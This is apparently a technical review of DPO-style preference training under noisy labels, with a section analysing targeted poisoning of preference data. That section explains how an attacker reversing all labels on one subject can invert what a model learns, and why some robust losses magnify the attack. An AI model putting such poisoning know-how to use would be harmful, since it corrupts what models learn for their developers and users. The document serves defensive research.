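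Chance differences between training runs can be as large as the differences between methods. Cho and colleagues trained DPO on clean UltraFeedback labels with three seeds and compared all three models with the first. Their average score on Vicuna was 41.3%. The first model should score 50% against itself, so the other two must have averaged about 37%, which means that changing only the seed lowered DPO's score by about 13 points. On the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the other two averaged about 45% by the same calculation. PLC-DPO's average over three seeds was 66.3% on Vicuna and 54.8% on UltraFeedback, with standard deviations of 7.0 and 1.6.

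The choice of settings can also favor a new method. Luo's team tried three values for RW-DPO's cut with one of the three seeds at a flip rate of 20%, and chose one by its validation loss. They kept it for all the two-epoch runs but used a different cut for the one-epoch runs. PLC-DPO ran with its published preset. Its inventors had compared three presets on their evaluation sets and used the most aggressive one for the main results. These advantages are modest, and PLC-DPO beat DPO with all 24 settings that Cho's team tried on clean labels, at win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. In Luo's simulations, by contrast, every method could use clean labels for tuning.

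The trained models range from under one billion to 12 billion parameters. Luo's and Cho's teams trained only low-rank adapters, and Fujisawa's team did the same for its two largest models. An adapter has less capacity to memorize individual flipped labels. Full training of a large model over several epochs, which none of these comparisons tests, might therefore do more damage to DPO. It might also make the margin-based methods less effective, because a flipped label no longer stands out once the model has memorized it.

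Supervised fine-tuning can also give a model information about the labels. Nishimori and colleagues first trained their reference model on the preferred responses, but they do not say whether they flipped the labels before or after this step. If they flipped them afterward, the reference model had already learned from the correct labels, and every method started with an advantage it would not have with real noisy data.

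### Why random flips are an easy test

Random flips leave the majority label correct, so with enough data even plain DPO usually ranks responses correctly. Luo and colleagues showed in simulations with a linear model that a robust method can then improve the ranking only a little. They measured the angle between the fitted and true preference directions, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

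| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 8.6° | 8.8° |
| DPO | 21.9° | 33.9° |
| rDPO | 21.9° | 33.9° |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 21.4° | 32.7° |
| PLC-DPO | 21.6° | 33.1° |
| RW-DPO | 21.7° | 32.4° |

No method improves on DPO's angle by more than half a degree under random flips, but the robust methods recover the strength of the preferences much better. The overall parameter error, relative to the length of the true parameter vector, is 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO. In a language model, preference strength affects how far the policy moves from the reference, which can change a win rate even if the ranking doesn't improve.

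When the flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, all the angles grow by more than 10 degrees, except with correct labels. The best method's angle is only 1.5 degrees smaller than DPO's. Real annotators who favor long or confident answers make this kind of error, so a method's score under random flips is weak evidence of how well it would work on their labels.

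## Targeted poisoning of preference data

An attacker who chooses which preference labels to reverse can concentrate the errors where they do the most damage, whereas randomly flipped pairs resemble the rest of the dataset. Guarantees that depend on averaging over random flips do not hold against such an attacker. In one experiment, rDPO ended at a quarter of DPO's distance from the clean policy when the flips were random, but at almost four times DPO's distance when they were chosen.

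### Why the corrections need random flips

If g is the margin for the correct label, a symmetric loss on the reversed label equals C − ℓ(g), so training minimizes the total loss on the untouched pairs minus the total loss on the reversed ones. When the reversed pairs are a random sample, subtracting their loss only multiplies the objective by 1 − 2ε, the factor from the symmetry proof. When they all concern one subject, minimizing the objective favors wrong answers on that subject.

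The effect on rDPO is easiest to calculate for a policy whose margin is linear in its parameters. Let v be the difference between the features of the better and the worse response. DPO pushes toward the better response with weight σ(−g) when the label is correct, and toward the worse one with weight σ(g) when the label is reversed. These weights add up to 1, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, reversing a label changes the pair's gradient by exactly βv, whatever the policy has learned.

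Let a be the sum of v over the flipped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, and let v̄ be the average of v over all pairs. The average gradient then differs from that of DPO on clean labels by

- DPO: βa
- rDPO: β(a − εv̄)/(1 − 2ε)
- cDPO: β((1 − 2ε)a + εv̄)

Random flips make a nearly equal to εv̄, so rDPO's error almost vanishes. An attacker can choose pairs that make a and εv̄ very different. At a flip rate of 30%, rDPO multiplies that difference by 2.5, while cDPO shrinks the attack's contribution to 40% of its size. However, cDPO also adds a pull toward an even split, even when no label is wrong. Smoothing could therefore help against a strong targeted attack even though it tends to hurt under random flips.

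### When every label on a subject is wrong

Suppose an attacker reverses the labels on all 1,000 pairs about one software library in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. If annotators prefer the better response 90% of the time, the reversed labels mark it as preferred only 10% of the time. The table shows what a policy would learn under each loss with unlimited data, if it has separate parameters for the library and the noise corrections are set for a flip rate of 1%.

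| Loss | Probability learned for the better response |
|---|---|
| DPO | 10% |
| cDPO | 11% |
| rDPO and exact noisy likelihood | 9% |
| Power loss, k = 0.5 | 1% |
| Sigmoid loss | 0% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0% |

The losses that resist random flips best do worst here, because they exaggerate whatever the local majority says.

A redescending loss gives a pair little weight only if the policy already prefers the response labeled as worse. Here the policy has learned nothing about the library from the other 99% of the data, so the poisoned pairs start at a margin of zero, where the sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 have their largest weights. As training continues, the policy learns to prefer the responses that the wrong labels favor. The pairs that contradict it are then the 10% still labeled correctly, and trimming by loss or reweighting by margin would remove or weaken those.

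The outcome is better if the policy can infer the right answers from related subjects. Suppose it has reached a margin of −2 on the poisoned labels before learning from them. Training on those pairs alone would then take about four times as many small steps to raise the margin to zero with the sigmoid loss as with DPO. If pairs on related subjects keep lowering the margin in the meantime, the delay may prevent the reversal.

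Without such related data, no loss function can solve the problem, because honest annotators who prefer the other response 90% of the time would produce the same labels. The missing information has to come from outside the dataset, but little of it is needed. If someone trustworthy relabeled five pairs on the subject, most of the new labels would contradict the poisoned policy 99% of the time. However, it is hard to know which subjects to check.

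### Flips tied to a feature

Label errors can also be concentrated without an attacker. Luo and colleagues simulated label flips tied to an irrelevant feature. The chance of a flip rises exponentially with the feature, so a pair one standard deviation higher is about seven times as likely to be mislabeled.

How much harm the flips do depends on the shape of the feature distribution. If the features are normally distributed, the flips affect labels on both sides equally, so their effects along the irrelevant feature cancel and DPO still learns the correct direction on average. If the features are skewed, these effects don't cancel, and DPO learns a preference for the irrelevant feature.

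In the skewed case, RW-DPO reduced the average relative error from DPO's 0.666 to 0.526, compared with 0.167 for training on correct labels. The angle to the true direction fell only from 33.9 to 32.4 degrees. RW-DPO thus closed 28% of the gap in relative error between DPO and training on correct labels, but only 6% of the gap in angle, so most of the improvement was in the strength of the preferences rather than their ranking.

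| Flip rate | Relative error, DPO | Relative error, RW-DPO | Angle, DPO | Angle, RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.407 | 0.266 | 15.9° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 0.602 | 0.388 | 24.3° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 0.759 | 0.599 | 37.0° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 0.897 | 0.852 | 58.2° | 58.6° |

RW-DPO corrects the direction by two or three degrees when flips are rare, but not at all when the flip rate is 40%. Someone with a poisoned dataset may lack the clean labels that Luo and colleagues used for tuning. The simulation also does not include an attacker who adapts to the defense.

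### Dropping the pairs that could do the most harm

Trim-K Robust-DPO, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, ranks pairs by how much reversing their labels could change the gradient and drops those at the top. Ordinary trimming drops the pairs with the highest loss. Trim-K does not try to identify the wrong labels. The possible change in the gradient is β times the length of v. Reversing a label changes the sign of v but not its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot alter the ranking.

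Trim-K computes each pair's impact once before training, drops the K pairs with the highest impact and runs DPO on the rest. K must be at least as large as the number of flips. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all pairs but gives the pair at rank r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K. It approaches Trim-K as τ goes to zero and DPO as τ grows.

The error that remains has two parts. Some flipped pairs may survive the trimming, and the loss of correctly labeled pairs biases the policy even if nobody has attacked the data. Suppose there are N pairs, S is the total impact of those dropped, and δ is the highest impact among those kept. For every set of at most K flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

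(trimming bias) + Kδ/(N − K),

where the trimming bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N.

A second theorem shows that if the gradient error is at most Δ, the trained parameters stay within Δ/μ of those that DPO reaches on clean data after the same number of steps. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most (Δ/μ)²/2. The constant μ measures how strongly the kept pairs constrain the parameters. It is the product of β², the smallest value of p(1 − p) on any kept pair, and the variance of the features in the direction where they vary least. The theorem assumes a log-linear policy and training that stays within a bounded region around the reference model.

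### How much the theorems promise

The explicit version of the bound is never better than the one for undefended DPO. Without trimming, K flips can move the gradient by at most S/N, and the allowance for trimming bias alone includes S/N. For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs have an impact of 1 and the rest have an impact of 0.2. The worst attack moves DPO's gradient by 0.010. Trim-K reduces this to 0.002, but the allowance for trimming bias is 0.012. Trim-K improves the guarantee only if the actual bias, which depends on the clean labels, is well below this allowance. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank robust methods.

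The guarantee also does not rule out a complete reversal on one subject. In the software-library example, suppose β is 1, every v has length 1 and the pairs on the library share a direction that no other pair uses. All pairs then have the same impact, so ranking them by impact does not separate out the poisoned ones. If none of the poisoned pairs are dropped, the attack term is about 0.01. But only about 1% of the kept pairs constrain the policy in that direction, so μ is at most about 0.0025. The bound on the parameters is therefore at least 4, which allows a margin on the subject to move from +2 to −2.

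Yang and colleagues also add a quadratic penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference parameters. This raises μ to μ + λ, which limits how far any attack can move the policy. The penalty also adds up to λR to the gradient error, where R is the radius of the training region, because it limits how far correct labels can move the policy too.

### Tests with chosen flips

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. They trained a linear policy on features from a small frozen text encoder, not a full language model. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest impact, or in a combination chosen to steer training toward a particular wrong policy. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) from DPO trained on clean labels, measured over 100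 candidate responses per prompt.

| Method | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

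rDPO had the correct flip rate and was by far the best method against random flips. Against the targeted attack it was the worst. The parameters of DPO ended 30.7 from the clean solution, and those of rDPO and Dr. DPO ended 54 to 58 away. The attacker's target was only 40.3 away, so both methods moved the policy farther from the clean solution than the attacker intended. For rDPO, this fits the magnification by a factor of 2.5.

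Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs the policy already agrees with, and Yang and colleagues suggest that these can be the poisoned ones. They ran Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 and batches of 25,600, where it should behave much like the sigmoid loss. The result is therefore a reason for caution about bounded losses in general, although they did not test the sigmoid loss itself, Hölder-DPO or cDPO.

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding those pairs, and Trim-K produced the same figure on clean data with K set to 30%. Against the targeted attack, plain Trim-K did worse than no defense. It dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with 27,768 correctly labeled pairs.

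This failure is less surprising given that about 35,000 of the 160,000 pairs had identical features for both responses, probably because a long prompt filled the encoder's 256-token window. Those pairs cannot affect training. If none of the flips fell on them, 38% of the informative pairs were flipped before trimming and 36% afterward.

The penalty provided most of the protection against the targeted attack. It reduced DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowered it to 0.118. When Yang and colleagues instead dropped the same number of informative pairs at random, the divergence was 0.009 higher, so the impact ranking helped somewhat.

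Trim-K with the penalty stayed near the reference model but finished 21.2 from the clean solution. The reference was halfway between the clean solution and the attacker's target, about 20.2 from each. By this measure, training on the poisoned data with the defense was slightly worse than not training at all.

The same caution applies to two other methods in the comparison, WDPO and KLDPO, which train for the worst case over datasets similar to the recorded one. They had the lowest divergences under the targeted attack (0.103 and 0.107), but their divergences were almost as high without any flipped labels (0.096 and 0.089). Much of their stability may therefore come from learning less from all labels, including correct ones.

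### The cost when the attack is small

An attacker who controls 30% of the labels is an extreme case. Yang and colleagues also tried smaller attacks on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each. The table gives the results for HH-RLHF. The divergence here is calculated over only the two recorded responses to each prompt, so these figures can't be compared with those above.

| Share flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
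|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the penalty does more damage than the attack. At 20% and above, the penalty helps, and trimming adds almost no further benefit. On the other two datasets, Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback, the penalty also starts to help at around 10% to 20%. A weaker penalty might work better against small attacks, but these tests used only one penalty strength.

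Trimming discards unusually informative pairs. In a log-linear policy, the information a pair provides about the parameters grows with the square of the length of v, so the 30% of pairs with the highest impact hold more than 30% of the information. Their responses also differ the most, so honest annotators may well make the fewest mistakes on them. Soft-Trim-K loses less than Trim-K does; on clean data with K wrongly set to 30%, its divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.018 for Trim-K.

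K is also hard to choose. With a fixed attack on 20% of HH-RLHF labels, the divergence of plain Trim-K rose from 0.082 with K = 0 to 0.110 with K = 32%. Yang and colleagues then selected K by comparing each policy with the clean one, which a real defender could not do. Plain Trim-K did best when it dropped nothing in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, the largest candidate K was best in most runs, but the gain over K = 0 was small.

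A preliminary test replaced the linear policy with a neural network with eight hidden units. Under a 30% targeted attack, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with the penalty and trimming. Plain Trim-K was again worse than DPO, at 0.297. The impact of a pair changes as the network learns, and recomputing it every 500 steps lowered the divergence with the penalty and trimming to 0.106. The theorems do not cover this case, and the results may not extend to a large language model with all its parameters in training.

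### Added pairs and average scores

Some attackers can add new pairs instead of reversing existing labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes this attack on RLHF and DPO under similar log-linear assumptions. Yang and colleagues cite its proof that misleading the learner may take many added pairs. Trim-K's guarantee does not apply here, because an attacker who writes the responses also influences their features and therefore their impact.

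*TPO* (2026) proposes another distributionally robust variant of DPO and compares it with rDPO and Dr. DPO under both random flips and flips chosen by margin, at rates from 10% to 40%. It measures robustness to poisoning by average accuracy on clean test pairs, which is reasonable for damage spread across a dataset but can miss a concentrated attack. If the software library accounts for 1% of the test pairs, a policy that gets them all wrong loses at most one percentage point of average accuracy.

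## Finding mislabeled pairs in public datasets

A trained policy gives every recorded label a model probability p, and a low p can point to a labeling error. Fujisawa and colleagues present this as a main use of Hölder-DPO. Their audit needs no clean labels and has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the whole dataset with the Hölder-DPO loss.
2. Compute p for every pair and use these values to estimate ε̂, the share of flipped labels.
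3. Sort the pairs by p.
4. Flag the share ε̂ of pairs with the lowest p.

Any trained policy could supply the ranking. What Hölder-DPO adds is the estimate of how many pairs to flag.

### Deriving the estimate

If flipped pairs have almost no effect, the model fits 1 − ε times the clean distribution, so Fujisawa and colleagues multiply it by a free constant ξ, whose best value should be close to 1 − ε. With A and B defined as for the Hölder divergence, the density power objective is

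γξ^(1+γ)B − (1 + γ)ξ^γA.

Setting its derivative with respect to ξ to zero gives ξ = A/B. If the model equals the clean distribution P, this ratio is

(1 − ε) + ε · (average of P^γ over flipped pairs) / (average of P^γ over clean pairs).

The second term is small if flipped labels are very improbable under the clean distribution.

As in the loss, Fujisawa and colleagues replace the integral B with an average over the recorded pairs. The ratio becomes E[p^γ]/E[p^(1+γ)], which is never below 1 because p is at most 1. The estimated share of flips would then never be positive. They prove this in an appendix and correct for it by multiplying the ratio by the average of p:

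ε̂ = 1 − E[p]·E[p^γ] / E[p^(1+γ)].

(The paper prints the estimate as the minimum of zero and this quantity. That would always be zero, so they must mean the maximum.)

The paper justifies the multiplier on the grounds that the estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and is exact when the policy gives every clean label p = 1 and every flipped label p = 0. But other multipliers, such as E[p²], also have these properties and give different estimates when the policy separates clean from flipped labels imperfectly.

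### Tests with known flips

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the audit on their IMDb sentiment task with 40% of labels flipped. The table gives their estimates and their precision, the share of flagged pairs that were flipped. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| γ | Estimated share | Precision | Flips found | Flip rate after removing flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
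| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

At the default γ = 2, the audit wrongly flags only about 3% of the clean pairs but misses almost half of the flips. At γ = 6, it finds most of the flips and wrongly flags about 11% of the clean pairs. The estimate is also nearly correct at γ = 6, but an auditor who doesn't know the true flip rate can't tell that this setting is the best.

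The estimate rises from γ = 2 onward partly because, for fixed model probabilities, increasing γ can never lower it. As γ grows, the estimate approaches one minus the ratio of the average p to the highest p. The small drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 is possible because each setting also produces a different policy, and therefore different probabilities.

At γ = 2, the estimate was accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then began to level off. An estimate of 24% on this task could therefore come from a true rate of about 24% or 40%. On Golden HH, both the estimates and the flags were nearly perfect. Both datasets suit the method because they contain few close comparisons.

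### What the estimate measures

The formula can be rewritten as

ε̂ = Cov(p, p^γ) / E[p^(1+γ)].

The numerator is zero when every pair has the same p and grows as the values spread out, so the estimate measures how much the policy's confidence varies across pairs. Flipped labels increase this variation, but so does a mix of easy and difficult comparisons.

Suppose a dataset has no errors, and the policy gives half of the labels p = 0.95 and the other half, which are ties, p = 0.5. At γ = 2, the averages of p, p² and p³ are 0.725, 0.576 and 0.491, so

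ε̂ = 1 − 0.725 × 0.576 / 0.491 = 15%.

The audit would then flag 15% of the pairs, all of them ties. If 5% of the labels on the easy pairs came from annotators who honestly preferred the other response, those labels would have p = 0.05 and the estimate would rise to 17%. Using E[p²] instead of E[p] as the multiplier would raise the original 15% to 32%.

The table applies the formula to other simple cases, again with γ = 2.

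| Labels and policy | True flip rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped pairs at margin −3, clean pairs at +3 | 20% | 19% |
| Flipped pairs at margin −1, clean pairs at +1 | 20% | 11% |
| Every pair a 60–40 preference, p matches the preference | 0% | 6% |
| Every pair a 60–40 preference, p pushed to 0 or 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Coin-flip labels, p = 0.5 on every pair | 50% | 0% |

The estimate works in the first row because the policy is confident and every clean label agrees with it. In the second row, the labels are the same but the policy is less confident, which halves the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on β and on how long the policy is trained. Before training, every p is 0.5 and the estimate is zero.

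Because the default loss is symmetric, it would produce the fourth row if given unlimited data and a flexible policy. The estimate would then be the share of labels that disagree with the majority. Real training stops well before this point, but the closer it gets, the more the formula treats disagreement as error.

### The audit of HH-RLHF

Fujisawa and colleagues applied the audit to three datasets without adding any label flips. HH-RLHF had the highest estimated mislabeling rate, about 25% with Phi-2 as the base model, or more than 40,000 flagged pairs out of roughly 170,000. They note that this agrees with earlier reports of substantial noise in the dataset.

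The agreement only weakly supports the figure, because on the IMDb task the same γ gave nearly the same estimate when the true flip rate was 40%. HH-RLHF also contains many close comparisons, which can raise the estimate even if no labels are wrong. But a policy that has memorized flipped labels gives them a high p, so the audit misses them. This is a risk because Fujisawa and colleagues compute p on the same pairs they train on for three epochs. Scoring each half of the dataset with a policy trained on the other half would reduce this risk.

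Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of the flagged pairs by hand and repeatedly found requests that a model should refuse but that both responses fulfilled. In their two printed examples, one user asks how to take cocaine and another asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. The annotator rejected the slightly more informative response each time. The researchers call these labels flipped "from a helpfulness perspective", but an annotator judging by harmlessness would have had good reason to choose the same labels, so the examples do not establish that the annotators made mistakes.

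Removing the flagged pairs improved every loss that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the filtered data had higher win rates than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. They conclude that simpler losses can work better once the wrong labels are gone. This suggests that Hölder-DPO may be more valuable for filtering a noisy dataset than for training the final model.

The improvement does not show that the removed labels were wrong. When both responses comply with a harmful request, DPO trains the model to favor one compliant response over the other, regardless of which is labeled better. Removing the pair can therefore help even if its label is correct. Removing near-ties might also help, since their labels carry little information. Training on the same data with the flagged labels reversed, or with an equal number of close comparisons removed, could separate these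 explanations, but Fujisawa and colleagues report neither test. Their judge was also a small model, GPT-4.1 nano according to the appendix, although the main text calls it GPT-4.

Repeating the audit requires some work because the README in Fujisawa and colleagues' repository contains the code for the loss, but not the code for the estimate or a list of flagged pairs.

### Other estimates for public datasets

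In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 6% in UltraFeedback. The highest share was 48%, for Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), and the lowest was 1.4%, for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labeled by both humans and language models.

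These figures appear to describe single responses rather than pairs. Pan and colleagues train a reward model on one response at a time, and their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice the number of pairs. A preference label records only which of two responses is better. A mediocre response can be preferred in one pair and rejected in the next, so a program that judges it alone may flag a correct label. SHP's 48% is close to what one might expect if the program could hardly predict the labels, and in that case it would not mean that half of them are wrong.

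*RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a method for directing human annotation to the samples that most need it, compared dataset labels with a model's preferences. The model's preferences differed from 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing these labels gave DPO a larger improvement over the fine-tuned starting model than leaving them unchanged. The paper infers that the reversal corrected more labels than it made wrong. If so, more than half of the reversed labels had been wrong, and more than 12.5% of HH-RLHF was mislabeled. But this assumes that win rates depend on the number of correct labels. Reversal may also have helped by making the labels more consistent, and therefore easier to learn.

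| Dataset | Source | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Fujisawa and colleagues | Hölder-DPO's estimate of flipped pairs | 25% |
| HH-RLHF | *RLTHF* | pairs whose label a model contradicts | 25% |
| HH-RLHF | Pan and colleagues | samples flagged by Cleanlab | 39% |
| UltraFeedback | Pan and colleagues | samples flagged by Cleanlab | 6% |

Both 25% figures for HH-RLHF come from a model's disagreement with the labels, so their match does not independently confirm an error rate. Some disagreement is inevitable even when the labels contain no errors. If every pair in an error-free dataset had a true margin of 1, even a perfect model of the annotators' preferences would contradict 27% of the labels.

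*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes two ways of identifying wrong labels. In the first, GPT-4o scores both responses, and the label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. The method then either removes the pair or reverses the label. The second trains reward models on the dataset itself and removes the pairs with the lowest margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The benchmark tests removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reports the best result. The percentage that most improves training may differ from the share of wrong labels.

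None of these estimates rests on people relabeling a random sample of the data.

### What one label can reveal

A better model could improve an audit, but only up to a limit that Luo and colleagues prove for a single label. Even when the true margin d is known exactly and the label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That test calls a label flipped whenever the label disagrees with the majority of annotators. It errs when an unflipped label records a minority opinion or when a flipped label matches the majority. At a margin of 2, it misjudges 12% of unflipped labels and 12% of flipped ones.

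Equal odds are unusual, since most datasets contain far fewer flipped labels than correct ones. When the flip rate ε is below one half, the lowest possible error is the smaller of ε and 1/(1 + e^|d|). The last column of the table gives the share of flips among labels that disagree with the majority when ε is 20%.

| True margin | True preference | Lowest error at equal odds | Flips among disagreeing labels at ε = 20% |
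|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 93% |

When the margin is below log 4 (about 1.39), a label that disagrees with the majority is more likely to be an honest minority choice than an error. Flagging none of these pairs therefore gives the highest accuracy, but it misses every flipped label among them.

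Luo and colleagues also prove that the chance of any method identifying every flip correctly goes to zero as the dataset grows, if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely and a fixed share of pairs have margins below some constant.

The limit helps explain the high precision on the IMDb task. A classifier determined the correct labels without randomness, so a perfect model would never disagree with a clean label.

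### Flags from a language model

Luo and colleagues ran a harder test, using RW-DPO on UltraFeedback with randomly flipped labels. They flagged a pair if its reliability weight fell below 1. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the flip rate after removing all flagged pairs.

| Flip rate | Pairs flagged | Flips found | Clean pairs flagged | Precision | Flip rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
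| 10% | 12.8% | 31% | 11% | 24% | 8% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 31% | 11% | 40% | 16% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 30% | 13% | 50% | 26% |

RW-DPO finds about three in ten flips, and at most half of its flags are correct. Precision rises with the flip rate mainly because there are more flips to find. At a flip rate of 10%, the flagged pairs contain 2.4 times as many flips as a random selection would, but at 30% they contain only 1.7 times as many.

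The share of pairs flagged is a poor estimate of the share mislabeled. It is too high when 10% of pairs are flipped and too low when 30% are. Tripling the flip rate adds only five percentage points to the flagged share, because most flags at low flip rates fall on clean pairs.

Part of the problem is that the model's preferences matched only 61% to 64% of the held-out labels in these runs, even though none of those labels had been flipped. Longer training can make the margins more informative. Precision was between 17% and 42% after one epoch, although those runs also used a lower threshold for flagging.

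The measured precision could be too low or too high, because the only errors it counts are the flips that Luo and colleagues added. They followed the benchmark of Cho and colleagues, who took UltraFeedback's labels as given. Some flagged pairs that count as clean may therefore have been mislabeled in the original dataset. If a random flip lands on a label that was already wrong, it corrects the label, but flagging that pair still counts as a success.

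Luo and colleagues recommend always reporting swamping, the share of reliable pairs that a method wrongly treats as flipped. In their view, whether a correction is usable depends on this rate, yet most papers omit it. Even a low rate can mean many mistakes. If 10% of the labels in a set of 100,000 pairs are wrong, a method that flags 11% of the reliable pairs and 31% of the mislabeled ones produces about 9,900 false flags and 3,100 correct ones.

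### Relabeling a random sample

To estimate how many labels are wrong, an auditor needs new judgments on random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs. Relabeling only the flagged pairs would measure the method's precision but not how many errors it missed. The new annotators should see the two responses in random order, without the original labels or the flags, and be able to record a tie.

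A disagreement between old and new labels is not necessarily an error, and a second new label for each pair helps to separate the two. Let a be the share of cases in which a new label agrees with the recorded one, and let b be the share in which two new labels agree with each other. If the new annotators make no errors, share the original annotators' preferences and choose independently, random flips at rate ε give

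1 − 2ε = (2a − 1) / (2b − 1).

This holds because honest disagreement lowers both a and b, while errors in the original labels lower only a. (The formula treats each label as a choice between two responses, so an auditor would have to split recorded ties at random.)

Suppose a method flags 25% of a dataset, and new labels agree with the recorded ones on 50% of the flagged pairs and 78% of the unflagged pairs. Weighted by group size, the overall agreement is a = 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 71%. If the new annotators agree with each other on 80% of pairs, weighted in the same way, then 1 − 2ε = (2 × 0.71 − 1)/(2 × 0.80 − 1) = 0.42/0.60 = 0.7, so the flip rate ε is 15%. Treating every disagreement with the recorded label as an error would give 29%.

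The calculation has to use the weighted totals rather than the flagged group alone, because a pair's chance of being flagged depends on its recorded label. With 400 pairs in each group, the standard error of the estimated flip rate would be about three percentage points. Errors that depend on content would bias the result, as would giving the new annotators different instructions. If the original annotators had to choose the less harmful response and the new ones had to choose the more helpful one, correct labels would look like flips.

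## When annotators disagree for good reason

A label that contradicts the majority may be a mistake, or it may reflect a careful annotator's preference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

With one label per pair, no loss can tell the two apart. Suppose 70% of the labels on some type of pair favor response A. Any of these situations could be behind that figure:

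- 70% of annotators prefer A, and nobody makes a mistake.
- 90% prefer A, and random errors flip 25% of the labels.
- Everyone prefers A, and random errors flip 30% of the labels.

All three produce the same labels with the same frequencies, so a given loss leads to the same policy in each case.

### A 70–30 split without errors

Suppose 70% of qualified annotators prefer A and every label is correct. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, the losses lead to these probabilities.

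| Loss | Probability learned for A |
|---|---|
| DPO | 70% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 70% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1.5 | 84% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 (default) | approaches 100% |
| Sigmoid loss | approaches 100% |
| rDPO, assumed flip rate 30% | approaches 100% |
| cDPO, assumed flip rate 30% | 58% |

Hölder-DPO divides the recorded log-odds by 2 − γ, which doubles them at γ = 1.5. A developer who finds that annotators contradict the majority 30% of the time could easily treat that disagreement as error and set rDPO's flip rate to 30%.

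Even DPO preserves the annotators' split only in the margin, not in the responses the policy generates. When DPO exactly fits a 70% preference for A over B, the margin is 0.85. If β is 0.1 and A and B are equally likely under the reference model, the trained policy is about 4,800 times as likely to produce A as B, so users would almost never see B.

### What people disagree about

Researchers need several labels for the same pair to find out why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two such datasets, built mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. Some annotators strongly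 preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

These percentages alone do not rule out error. If everyone had the same preferences but made random mistakes 12% of the time, four annotators would still disagree on about 40% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the divided pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

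| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
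| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

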